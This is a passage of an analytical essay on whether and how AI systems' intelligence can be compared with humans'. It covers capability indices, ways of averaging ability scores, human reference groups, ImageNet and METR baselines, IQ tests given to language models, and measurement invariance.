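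In Ho and colleagues' results from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a steepness of 2, the formula predicts a score of 27% for GPT-4 and 75% for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues chose the zero point of the scale by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0, so the capability numbers don't show that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4. The published index rescales these numbers to make them easier to read.

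Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability, though they acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Benchmark averages also hide problems with individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how analyzing single questions can reveal that a benchmark partly measures familiarity with its format, or with questions that leaked into the training data.

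The index does not include Ana or any other individual person. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so Ana would have to take at least four, and some benchmarks have thousands of questions. Published human scores can't replace hers, because they usually come from different people on different benchmarks, and combining them would describe a composite of those people.

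Even if Ana had the patience, the index might not measure her ability well, because the benchmarks' difficulties are estimated from models' scores and people may find different things difficult. Suppose she scores 95% on a visual puzzle benchmark that models find very hard (difficulty 3) and 50% on a trivia benchmark that they find easy (difficulty 0), and both benchmarks have a steepness of 1. Her capability would be 5.9 based on the puzzles and 0 based on the trivia. The fitted value would lie somewhere in between and predict neither score well. The comparison lacks measurement invariance, which means that a score represents the same ability in both groups. Without it, we can use the index to see which model is ahead of the others, but not whether that model is smarter than any person.

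### Averages that punish weakness

Even with scores for people and machines on the same abilities, one would still need a rule for combining them, and the result can depend heavily on the rule. Suppose a machine scores 100% of human level on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 0 because one score is 0.

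Both belong to a family of generalised means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores, and $p$ determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The arithmetic mean has $p = 1$, the geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes weaknesses even more, has $p = -1$. If the machine's lowest score rises from 0 to 10%, these three means become 91%, 79% and 53%.

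Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes calculating the mean for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averaging the results. He applied this to published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten broad abilities, where 100% represents a well-educated adult. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with 27% and 58% under the arithmetic mean, the method originally used with those scores.

GPT-5 loses so much mainly because it scored 0 for storing new long-term memories. That score should make its geometric mean exactly 0, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid this, and reports 16%. If that number were a thousand times smaller, the mean would be about 8%. His combined measure is less sensitive to this choice because half of its range lies above $p = 0$, where a single zero doesn't make the result zero.

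The choice of rule also affects how much progress an improvement represents. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 55%.

Fourati defends his measure by comparing its results with benchmark scores. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on a benchmark of abstract puzzles, which is closer to his measure's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, close to his measure's 7%. This isn't persuasive, because the percentages measure different things and there is no reason for them to agree. He also uses a different benchmark for each model.

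Fourati's better argument is that some abilities depend on others. An assistant that reasons brilliantly but forgets everything overnight can't manage a long project, so a strict mean is more accurate for such work. But Fourati also claims that a system that fails completely in memory or perception can't be general, whatever its average. The writer Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would presumably have scored 0 for both visual and auditory processing on his list of ten abilities. Her geometric mean would then have been 0, yet she clearly had general intelligence. She worked around her missing senses with touch, language and other people's help, and a forgetful machine can similarly keep notes. How much a weakness should count depends on whether the task allows something else to replace the missing ability, so no single value of $p$ is right for every task.

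### The case against a linear scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) think the search for the right formula is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter did, by success at achieving goals in environments. To turn performance across the many possible goals and environments into one number, someone has to divide them into types, give each type a weight and choose a rule for combining the results. They argue that for any model built this way, another is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Fourati's 24% and the original 58%, both calculated from the same ten scores, illustrate this.

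They also object to using people as the standard, because a scale built around what people do well will favour people. Humans acquire language easily but are poor at abstract logic, and they can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or sense electric fields in water.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", much better at some tasks than others even within one subject. If so, an absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't prove that a system has the broad abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

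This is a strong argument against treating any one number as the level of a machine's intelligence, but some of its support is weaker, such as the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills are largely separate. Psychologists who correlate test results find a moderate positive relationship between these skills. Within the human population, a single number leaves out a lot but is far from arbitrary. The problem is much worse when comparing people with machines, because their patterns of strengths can be so different.

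Someone who accepts all of this can still make some comparisons, because a partial ordering can rank some pairs even if it leaves others unranked. Dominance gives one such ordering, since it holds whatever the weights, but it settles few cases. A looser test is whether one side comes out ahead under all *reasonable* weights. Suppose a chess program scores 100 at chess and 0 at 19 other tasks, while a person scores 30 at chess and 60 at each of the others. Neither dominates the other, but the person has the higher weighted average unless chess gets more than about 46% of the total weight, which hardly anyone would defend.

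Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept a judgement of this kind themselves when they grant that chess machines are narrower than people on almost any plausible measure. Current language models are harder to compare with people because they are good at many more things than chess, and reasonable people can reach opposite verdicts by weighting those abilities differently.

Researchers can also report a profile, which gives a separate score for each ability, without averaging the scores. Lexin Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe (2025), short for "annotated demand levels", to produce such profiles. It rates each test question on 18 scales for how much it requires abilities such as logical reasoning and particular kinds of knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The ratings follow written descriptions of the levels and don't depend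 on which models got the question right, so in principle a person could have a profile on the same scales.

Suppose a model reaches level 5 in knowledge and level 2 in spatial reasoning, while Cy reaches 3 and 4. The model is the better choice for a task that demands level 4 knowledge and almost no spatial reasoning, and Cy is the better choice for the reverse. If a task demands level 4 in both, each will probably fail alone, though they might manage it together.

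## Choosing the people for the comparison

A profile can show where Cy does better or worse than a model, but Cy is only one person. To compare the model with people in general, researchers have to decide whose scores to collect. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a detailed proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), for comparing AI systems with a broad sample of adults, one mental ability at a time. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people can do.

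### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

The AI system first takes a wide range of tests. Each test should target a particular ability, and its questions should be secret so that they can't have appeared in the system's training data. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tests should also vary in difficulty and format, since the format alone, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower a score.

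A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). They chose this group because real-world work uses knowledge that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. The choice probably makes the standard somewhat harder to meet, and it leaves out most adults in countries where few people finish high school.

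The last step is to calculate, for each faculty, the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues don't average the ten resulting percentiles. To combine the tasks within each faculty, they suggest either simple aggregation or item response theory.

They describe three profiles that a system might have:

- It scores below the sample's median on at least one faculty. They would expect this system to struggle with at least some real-world tasks.
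- It scores above the median on all ten. They say that it can match at least 50% of the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
- It scores at the 99th percentile on all ten. They say that it can match almost anyone in the sample, but want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions. (Their text uses the 99th percentile, while the caption to their illustration describes a system that beats the best person in the sample on every faculty.)

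The 50% figure is right for each faculty separately, but not for whole people. Someone with a poor memory may have excellent social skills. If scores follow bell curves and every two faculties have a 0.5 correlation, the top of the range Ilić and Gignac give for human tests, only one person in 11 is below the median on all ten. A system just above the median on every faculty would therefore outscore about 9% of the sample on all ten, and the rest would beat it on at least one.

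The 99th percentile is much more demanding, but 1% of the sample still does better than the system on each faculty. The share of the sample that outperforms it on at least one of the ten faculties can range from 1%, if the same people do better every time, to 10%, if different people do.

Nobody could draw up a full profile when the framework came out, because many of the tests didn't exist. In the announcement *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them.

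### Skilled adults as the reference group

In 2023, DeepMind researchers had ranked AI systems against a different group, adults with the skill relevant to each task (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position: Levels of AGI*). They would judge a system's English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
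| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

A system can earn a level either for one narrow task or as a general AI. To earn a level as a general AI, it has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark for this and didn't specify what share of tasks would be enough.

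Changing the reference group makes a big difference for rare skills. If 5% of adults can program, a system that matches the median programmer is at the 50th percentile of programmers but beats 97.5% of all adults. If only 1% of adults can read Biblical Hebrew, the worst of these readers is at the 99th percentile of all adults.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a post that defines AGI by how long the tasks it can do would take an expert, recommends comparing machines with experts because most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at chess or coding is neither well defined nor very relevant. This argument is convincing for chess and coding but less so for attention or social cognition, which nearly every adult uses daily. For those abilities, a representative sample seems sensible. Burnell and colleagues include both kinds of ability in their faculties, since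 they count legal, medical and coding knowledge as part of memory.

Comparing a machine with skilled adults is a harder test than it looks. A Competent general AI has to match the median accountant at accounting and the median translator at translation. Hardly anyone could do this across most skills, so the standard is again a composite, this time of average practitioners.

Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own standard. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than "most people are able to draw". Most people can't draw well, so beating them doesn't show much about how DALL-E 2 would rank among illustrators. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the ten abilities that Fourati rescored, uses the well-educated adult instead, who presumably draws about as well as most people.

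### Why a sample can't establish "smarter than any human"

Even a perfect score against a representative sample wouldn't show that a machine is smarter than *any* human, because the sample almost certainly leaves out the best people. For a random sample of 1,000, the chance of including at least one person from the top one in a million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. To have an even chance of including one such person, researchers would need to test roughly 700,000 people.

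On average, 0.1% of the population is better than the best person in a sample of 1,000. In a population of five billion adults, that is about five million people. A machine that beat everyone in the sample might still be worse than all five million.

The sample's best score is also a very unstable standard. In nine out of ten samples of 1,000 people, the share of the population above the best person is between 0.005% and 0.3%, so one team's top scorer may be far more exceptional than another's. The 99th percentile is steadier. For the person ranked tenth in such a sample, the corresponding range is about 0.5% to 1.6%. Burnell and colleagues mention the sample maximum as a somewhat stronger test, but warn that its uncertainty is hard to quantify. Luck adds to the problem, because the top scorer is usually both very good and lucky on the day.

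It usually makes more sense to look for the best people directly than to fit a curve to the sample's scores and extend it to the top one in a million. The shape of the curve at that level is a guess, since the sample contains nobody who could confirm it. Finding the best people is easy in chess, which has champions and a world ranking, but harder for abilities that have no world ranking, such as paying attention or understanding other people.

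### How wide the human range is

The choice of people matters less if the gap in intelligence between the median adult and the best is small, because a machine that passes one will soon pass the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, defended this view in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from 2008. In everyday life, he wrote, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On his scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two almost touching and a long line continuing to the right. He argued that all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was cleverer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in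 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reached a conclusion closer to Hofstadter's. *The range of human intelligence* points out that the best people are often many times better than mediocre ones, even within a trade. A laboratory's most productive researchers were often at least ten times as productive as its least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. AI Impacts grants that such differences may come from learning or from non-cognitive skills.

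The group also measured, in separate articles, how long machines took to cross the human range in chess, Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft, image recognition and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

| Task | Stretch of the human range | Time machines took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to above the best human | Over 30 years |
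| English draughts | Beginner to above the best human | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The chess figure runs from 1957, when a program played at about 800 on the Elo scale (a rating calculated from a player's results), to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. AI Impacts notes that the early rating comes from a diagram without sources. It is also a beginner's rating. Starting from an average player's rating, about 1500, would have made the crossing shorter.

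These figures measure performance, so they don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about brains. AI Impacts compares people to runners, whose bodies have nearly identical designs even though the fastest run a mile in about a quarter of the time mediocre runners need. Einstein's brain may also be very similar to everyone else's and still perform very differently. AI Impacts adds that this variation is weak evidence about how hard it is to build a better mind, because breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse even if the machine was hard to design. Anyone choosing a reference group needs to know how much performance varies, and the evidence mostly supports a wide range.

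The AI Impacts evidence is limited. Four of the six tasks are games, and the number of years machines took to cross the range of human ability depends on funding and faster computers as well as on how wide the range is. The choice of tasks may also exaggerate how long the crossing takes. Machines went almost at once from being unable to do long multiplication to being better at it than anyone, but AI Impacts says it left arithmetic out because it hadn't looked into it enough.

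*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* tries to reconcile the two views. It suggests that human brains, which evolved for other purposes, play chess so inefficiently that beginners are barely better than the worst possible player. That would make the human range wide in chess and narrow in tasks that suit the brain. But driving suits the brain, and the essay reports that self-driving cars had stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. It also suggests that machines stay in the human range for a long time because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, such as coping with ice on the road. In that case, part of the time in the table reflects this unevenness, and the machine may never have resembled a mediocre human.

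Language models have improved faster than chess programs did. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, using only technical and scientific benchmarks.

| Group | Estimated capability | When the best models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
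| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet when the post appeared |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Not yet when the post appeared |

If these values are right, models took about three years to go from the level of the average human to that of the expert. Top performers are about as far above the expert as the expert is above the average human, so "better than experts" and "better than anyone" are very different claims even on this scale.

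A capability scale built from models' scores may not measure people properly, so the numbers are tentative. To address this, the post left out benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, but this removes some of the best evidence that people and models differ. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) instead divides the scale into four kinds of ability. On this divided scale, the best models in summer 2026 had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. When working as agents, they were only reaching the level of the skilled generalist. In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average human but were still behind experts.

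### How "human level" is constructed

The Rosetta Stone post also warns that data on human performance are sparse and inconsistently collected. A "human level" score can be based on very few people, as it was for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. The person or program being tested sees a picture, names up to five categories, and scores a point if the right one is among them.

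AI Impacts' researchers and some of their friends tried the task to find out how well untrained people do. The five participants scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. They had no time limit, so their scores partly reflected patience. AI Impacts says machines passed beginner level in 2012, when the program AlexNet got about 85% right, although at least one of the five beginners had scored higher.

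The trained level is based on even fewer people. The creators of the ImageNet contest had two annotators learn many of the categories, and AI Impacts used the result of the better one, who got 5.1% of 1,500 images wrong. In 2015 a program got 4.5% of another set of images wrong, and AI Impacts lists this as the superhuman milestone. With 1,500 images, the annotator's result has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so the program's lead could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts also acknowledges that nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do, since few people sort pictures into these categories as a hobby.

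The answer key can also be flawed. Karlsson's blog post *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* describes a later study that accepted several correct labels per picture and separated broad categories from fine distinctions such as dog breeds. Under this scoring, the median person got 99% right and the best program got 95%. In the earlier test, people had recognised the dogs but lost points for not knowing the breeds.

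In medicine, the answer key often consists of other experts' opinions. The studies of diabetic retinopathy that AI Impacts collected usually compared individual experts with the pooled judgement of several. A doctor who disagrees with the panel gets a lower score even if she is right. In such a study, a program at "expert level" predicts the panel's judgement about as well as one expert does. This is useful, but it doesn't make the program as good as the panel.

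*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who compare a model with people to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also report which resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference. Reporting these details doesn't improve a poor sample, but it lets readers see how small or unrepresentative the sample is.

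The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To set these times, METR uses professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' relevant experience on average and mostly attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Less experienced people would probably need longer for the same tasks, which would make every model's time horizon look longer even if the models hadn't changed.

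METR also recorded how often these people succeeded, but has given those results little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using them anyway. It finds the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the human participants, and calculates that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. This method compares models with people directly, but it favors the model whenever a participant gives up. If people abandoned a long task because the pay wasn't worth it, their success rate may be well below what they could have achieved.

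## Giving machines intelligence tests made for people

Human baselines for AI benchmarks often come from a few volunteers. Publishers of intelligence tests have much better data, because they try out their questions on large samples of people before selling a test. IQ tests are therefore a tempting way to compare a machine with people, since the human scores already exist.

### How an IQ score is made

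The best-known test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). Its fourth edition has ten main subtests in four groups. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) lists these groups as verbal comprehension (such as defining words), perceptual reasoning (such as completing a visual pattern), working memory (such as repeating a string of digits) and processing speed (such as copying symbols quickly).

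The examiner adds up the points on each subtest. *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), an early attempt to give an AI program a Wechsler test for young children, explains that psychologists care mainly about how this raw total compares with other people's. The publisher has already given the test to a norm sample, a group that represents the population, and uses the results to convert each raw total into a scaled score. Scaled scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 3. The examiner then combines the scaled scores into an index for each group of subtests and a full-scale IQ, which all have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

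If scores follow a bell curve,

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a person is above the average. About 84% of people score below 115, 98% below 130 and 99.9% below 145. An IQ is therefore a kind of rank. Someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20% more intelligent than someone with 100.

An IQ score is a rank relative to people of the same age. A 25-year-old and a 75-year-old can both have an IQ of 100 with quite different raw scores. A language model has no age, so testers have to choose an age group to compare it with.

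A person who ranked first among eight billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. No norm sample supports such a score. The best person in a sample of 2,000 will typically be at about the one-in-2,000 level, or an IQ of 149, so the sample provides no example of how someone with an IQ of 195 would perform. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a commentator's page, puts the limit of reliable scores at about 155, even with extended Wechsler norms.

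*What AI scores while we can still keep score* produces higher scores by using mathematics competitions instead of an IQ test. It estimates that one American in 8 million achieves a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and gives any AI system that does so a "Math-IQ equivalent" of 177. The estimate treats everyone who never entered as if they had tried and failed. Most teenagers never train for the Olympiad, so the true rarity of the talent is unknown. The Olympiad also tests only mathematics.

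### What language models have scored

In March 2024, a tester gave several chatbots the online test of Mensa Norway, part of an international society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 visual pattern puzzles. According to *AIs ranked by IQ*, ChatGPT-4 got a score only after the tester described the patterns in words, as if to a blind person. It averaged 13 correct answers over two runs, for an estimated IQ of 85.

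The website Tracking AI has published scores for newer models on the Norwegian test and on an "offline" test whose questions are not on the internet.

| Model | Reported | Mensa Norway (public) | Offline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | March 2024 | 85 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 136 | 116 |
| xAI's Grok-4 Expert Mode | Undated | 136 | 126 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT 5.4 Pro (Vision) | April 2026 | 145 | – |

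CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports the o3 scores as averages of seven runs, without confidence intervals. The last two rows are less reliable because they come from articles on small news sites, Aigazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests* and Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). The upward trend is clear enough, and *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) found it on both kinds of test.

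The choice of test matters a lot for o3, since a score of 136 would put a person in the top 1% and a score of 116 only in the top 14%. The 2026 score of 145 is the highest the Norwegian test gives, so the test can no longer show which of the best models is ahead or by how much. The test contains only pattern puzzles, so it covers about as much as one of the WAIS's ten subtests.

Researchers have also given models the WAIS itself. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) describes how they turned its questions into prompts. They couldn't calculate a full-scale IQ for any model, because that requires the processing speed index, whose subtests involve working with a pencil. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports the other three indices for six models from 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the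 answers.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the three indices included one as high as 150 and one as low as 50. Only about one person in 2,300 scores that high, and about the same proportion score that low. The simple average of its three scores is 112, which would suggest someone a little brighter than most but doesn't describe any of its actual abilities.

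These models are old, and the WAIS is too easy for newer ones in some areas, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote harder questions of similar kinds and gave them to six Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one set of puzzles, the model is given balanced scales and must work out which shapes would balance another scale. The set has one version in words and one in pictures.

| Percentage correct | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
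|---|---|---|---|
| Balance puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Balance puzzles in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues see a sharp divide between reasoning in words and reasoning in pictures, and suspect a limit in how the models are built. Their own table doesn't support this well. Gemini 2.5 Pro did show the divide, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of the 39 balance puzzles in either version, so picture skills came later than verbal ones. These results are also hard to compare with people's because the new scale uses models as its reference group. It doesn't show whether people would find it easy or difficult to score 80% on the missing details.

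Newer evidence still points to uneven abilities. In *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, Petrova (2026) reports on a study in which commercial and open-source models did very well on verbal questions but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles.

### When the same score means different things

If a person scores 150 for working memory on an intelligence test, a psychologist can infer how well they will cope with a complicated set of instructions. The same inference about GPT-4 Turbo would require the test to have measurement invariance, meaning that a score represents the same ability in a machine as in a person.

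Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain this with a standard model of test scores:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on question or subtest $i$, and $\xi$ is the ability that the test is supposed to measure. The starting level $\alpha_i$ is what someone with zero ability would get on average, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is chance. A test is invariant if

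$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores and $g$ is the group. In words, people and machines with the same ability have the same chance of getting each possible score. Once we know the ability, it doesn't help to know who or what took the test.

Suppose that for people, ignoring chance, a vocabulary score equals 2 plus 0.8 times reasoning ability. Cy has an average ability of 10, so he scores 10. For language models, which are trained on far more text than he has read, the score might be 15 plus 0.1 times ability. A model with the same ability as Cy then scores 16, better than 98% of people. Applying the human formula to that score would put the model's reasoning ability at 17.5.

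Training can produce this error directly if a model has seen the questions. Mensa Norway's puzzles are public, and a model may have read discussions of the answers. o3 scored 20 points higher on the public test and Grok-4 scored 10 points higher, which fits this explanation. These gaps don't measure the effect exactly, because the two tests contain different puzzles and may differ in difficulty. A better check would be to reword or redraw the same puzzles and see how far the score falls.

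Invariance also fails if machines are strong in one ability but weak in another that usually accompanies it in people. People with large vocabularies also tend to be good at spotting what is missing from a picture, because scores on most mental tests correlate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the top score for vocabulary and one of the lowest possible scores for missing details. Ilić and Gignac found positive correlations across language models, but all of the models could still be far above people on one test and far below them on another.

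Finally, a test's format can favor either people or machines. When researchers translate visual puzzles into text, they remove the work of seeing the shapes. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) discusses a study in which Webb and colleagues turned Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, into grids of digits. Models solved many of these puzzles, and the digits arguably preserve the reasoning, but the human norms come from pictures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models both versions, but its human average of 81%, taken from earlier research, applies only to the pictures. Describing a puzzle "as if to a blind person" helps even more, because the describer has to choose which features to mention, and noticing the relevant features is much of the puzzle. The top ten models in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models*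 (2025), a June 2025 ranking by Norwegian test score, were all text-only.

The working memory scores have a similar problem. Ana hears a string of digits once and has to hold it in her head. A language model has the digits in its prompt the whole time, which is more like reading them off a sheet of paper. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues extended these tasks to strings of up to 1,600 items, while the WAIS stops at eight or nine. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly. This result is useful, but it provides little evidence about the kind of memory the WAIS measures.

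### Evidence on whether the tests work

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a machine's score on a human test as a measurement of a human trait. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot had died. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) also calls the use of human ability tests for AI "fundamentally misleading".

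The argument is strongest against personality tests, which Sühr and colleagues use as their main example. A model that gives the same answer to every statement can score near the human average, because agreeing with some statements raises the score and agreeing with others lowers it. It is much harder to do well on an IQ test by accident, since the questions have right answers. A model that solves new pattern puzzles has a real ability to do so, whatever that ability is called, but it is a mistake to infer from its score that it has all the other abilities a person with that score would have.

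A statistical test for invariance estimates the starting levels and loadings separately for people and for models, then checks whether they match. This requires a sample of each, but Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be, or whether a model counts as one individual or a whole population, since it can adopt many different personas.

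In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether a model's answers predict its behaviour. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them related practical tasks. For sexism, the task was to write reference letters for men and women. Most answers stayed the same when the researchers reworded a statement, but reversing the order of the options made them much less consistent. Scores on the questionnaires also correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. But the scores didn't match behaviour. For sexism and racism, models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias in the task.

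Some evidence also favours human tests. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, asked four older models to rate 13 statements about shopping on Amazon, such as whether its product recommendations are easy to understand. The answers mostly passed the usual checks of validity, and the newer of the four models did better. However, the method made consistent answers likely. To get variety, the researchers started each questionnaire with a random answer and had the model predict each further answer from the ones before it. A model that imitates a plausible shopper well will pass. Passing shows some understanding of how people answer questionnaires, but not that the model has attitudes to shopping.

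None of these questionnaires measures intelligence, so they can't show whether IQ tests work for machines. A check like Jung and colleagues' for IQ tests would look at whether models with higher IQ scores do better at ordinary work, and whether a model with an IQ of 130 works about as well as a person with the same score. The second condition is the important one for comparing machines with people, and the WAIS profiles suggest that models from 2024 would have failed it badly.

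### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, uses human tests more systematically. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues score machines on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores correlate in people. The model divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and each of these into narrow ones, such as mentally rotating a shape. Most major IQ tests since the late 1990s have followed it to some degree.

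| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is one point lower than the 58% that Fourati used when he tried stricter ways of averaging the ten scores. Both models date from before 2026, and the newest models would probably do better at least on visual processing, given how much the Gemini models improved on picture puzzles.

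Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4's working memory 2 points out of 10, while the closely related GPT-4 Turbo got a working memory index of 150 on the WAIS. These results don't contradict each other, because the WAIS version used only text, and text tasks account for only 2 of the 10 points. The other 8 are for remembering sounds, images and videos, and for linking what one hears with what one sees. A working memory score can therefore be almost perfect or very low depending on which tasks the test includes, even though both tests draw on human psychology.

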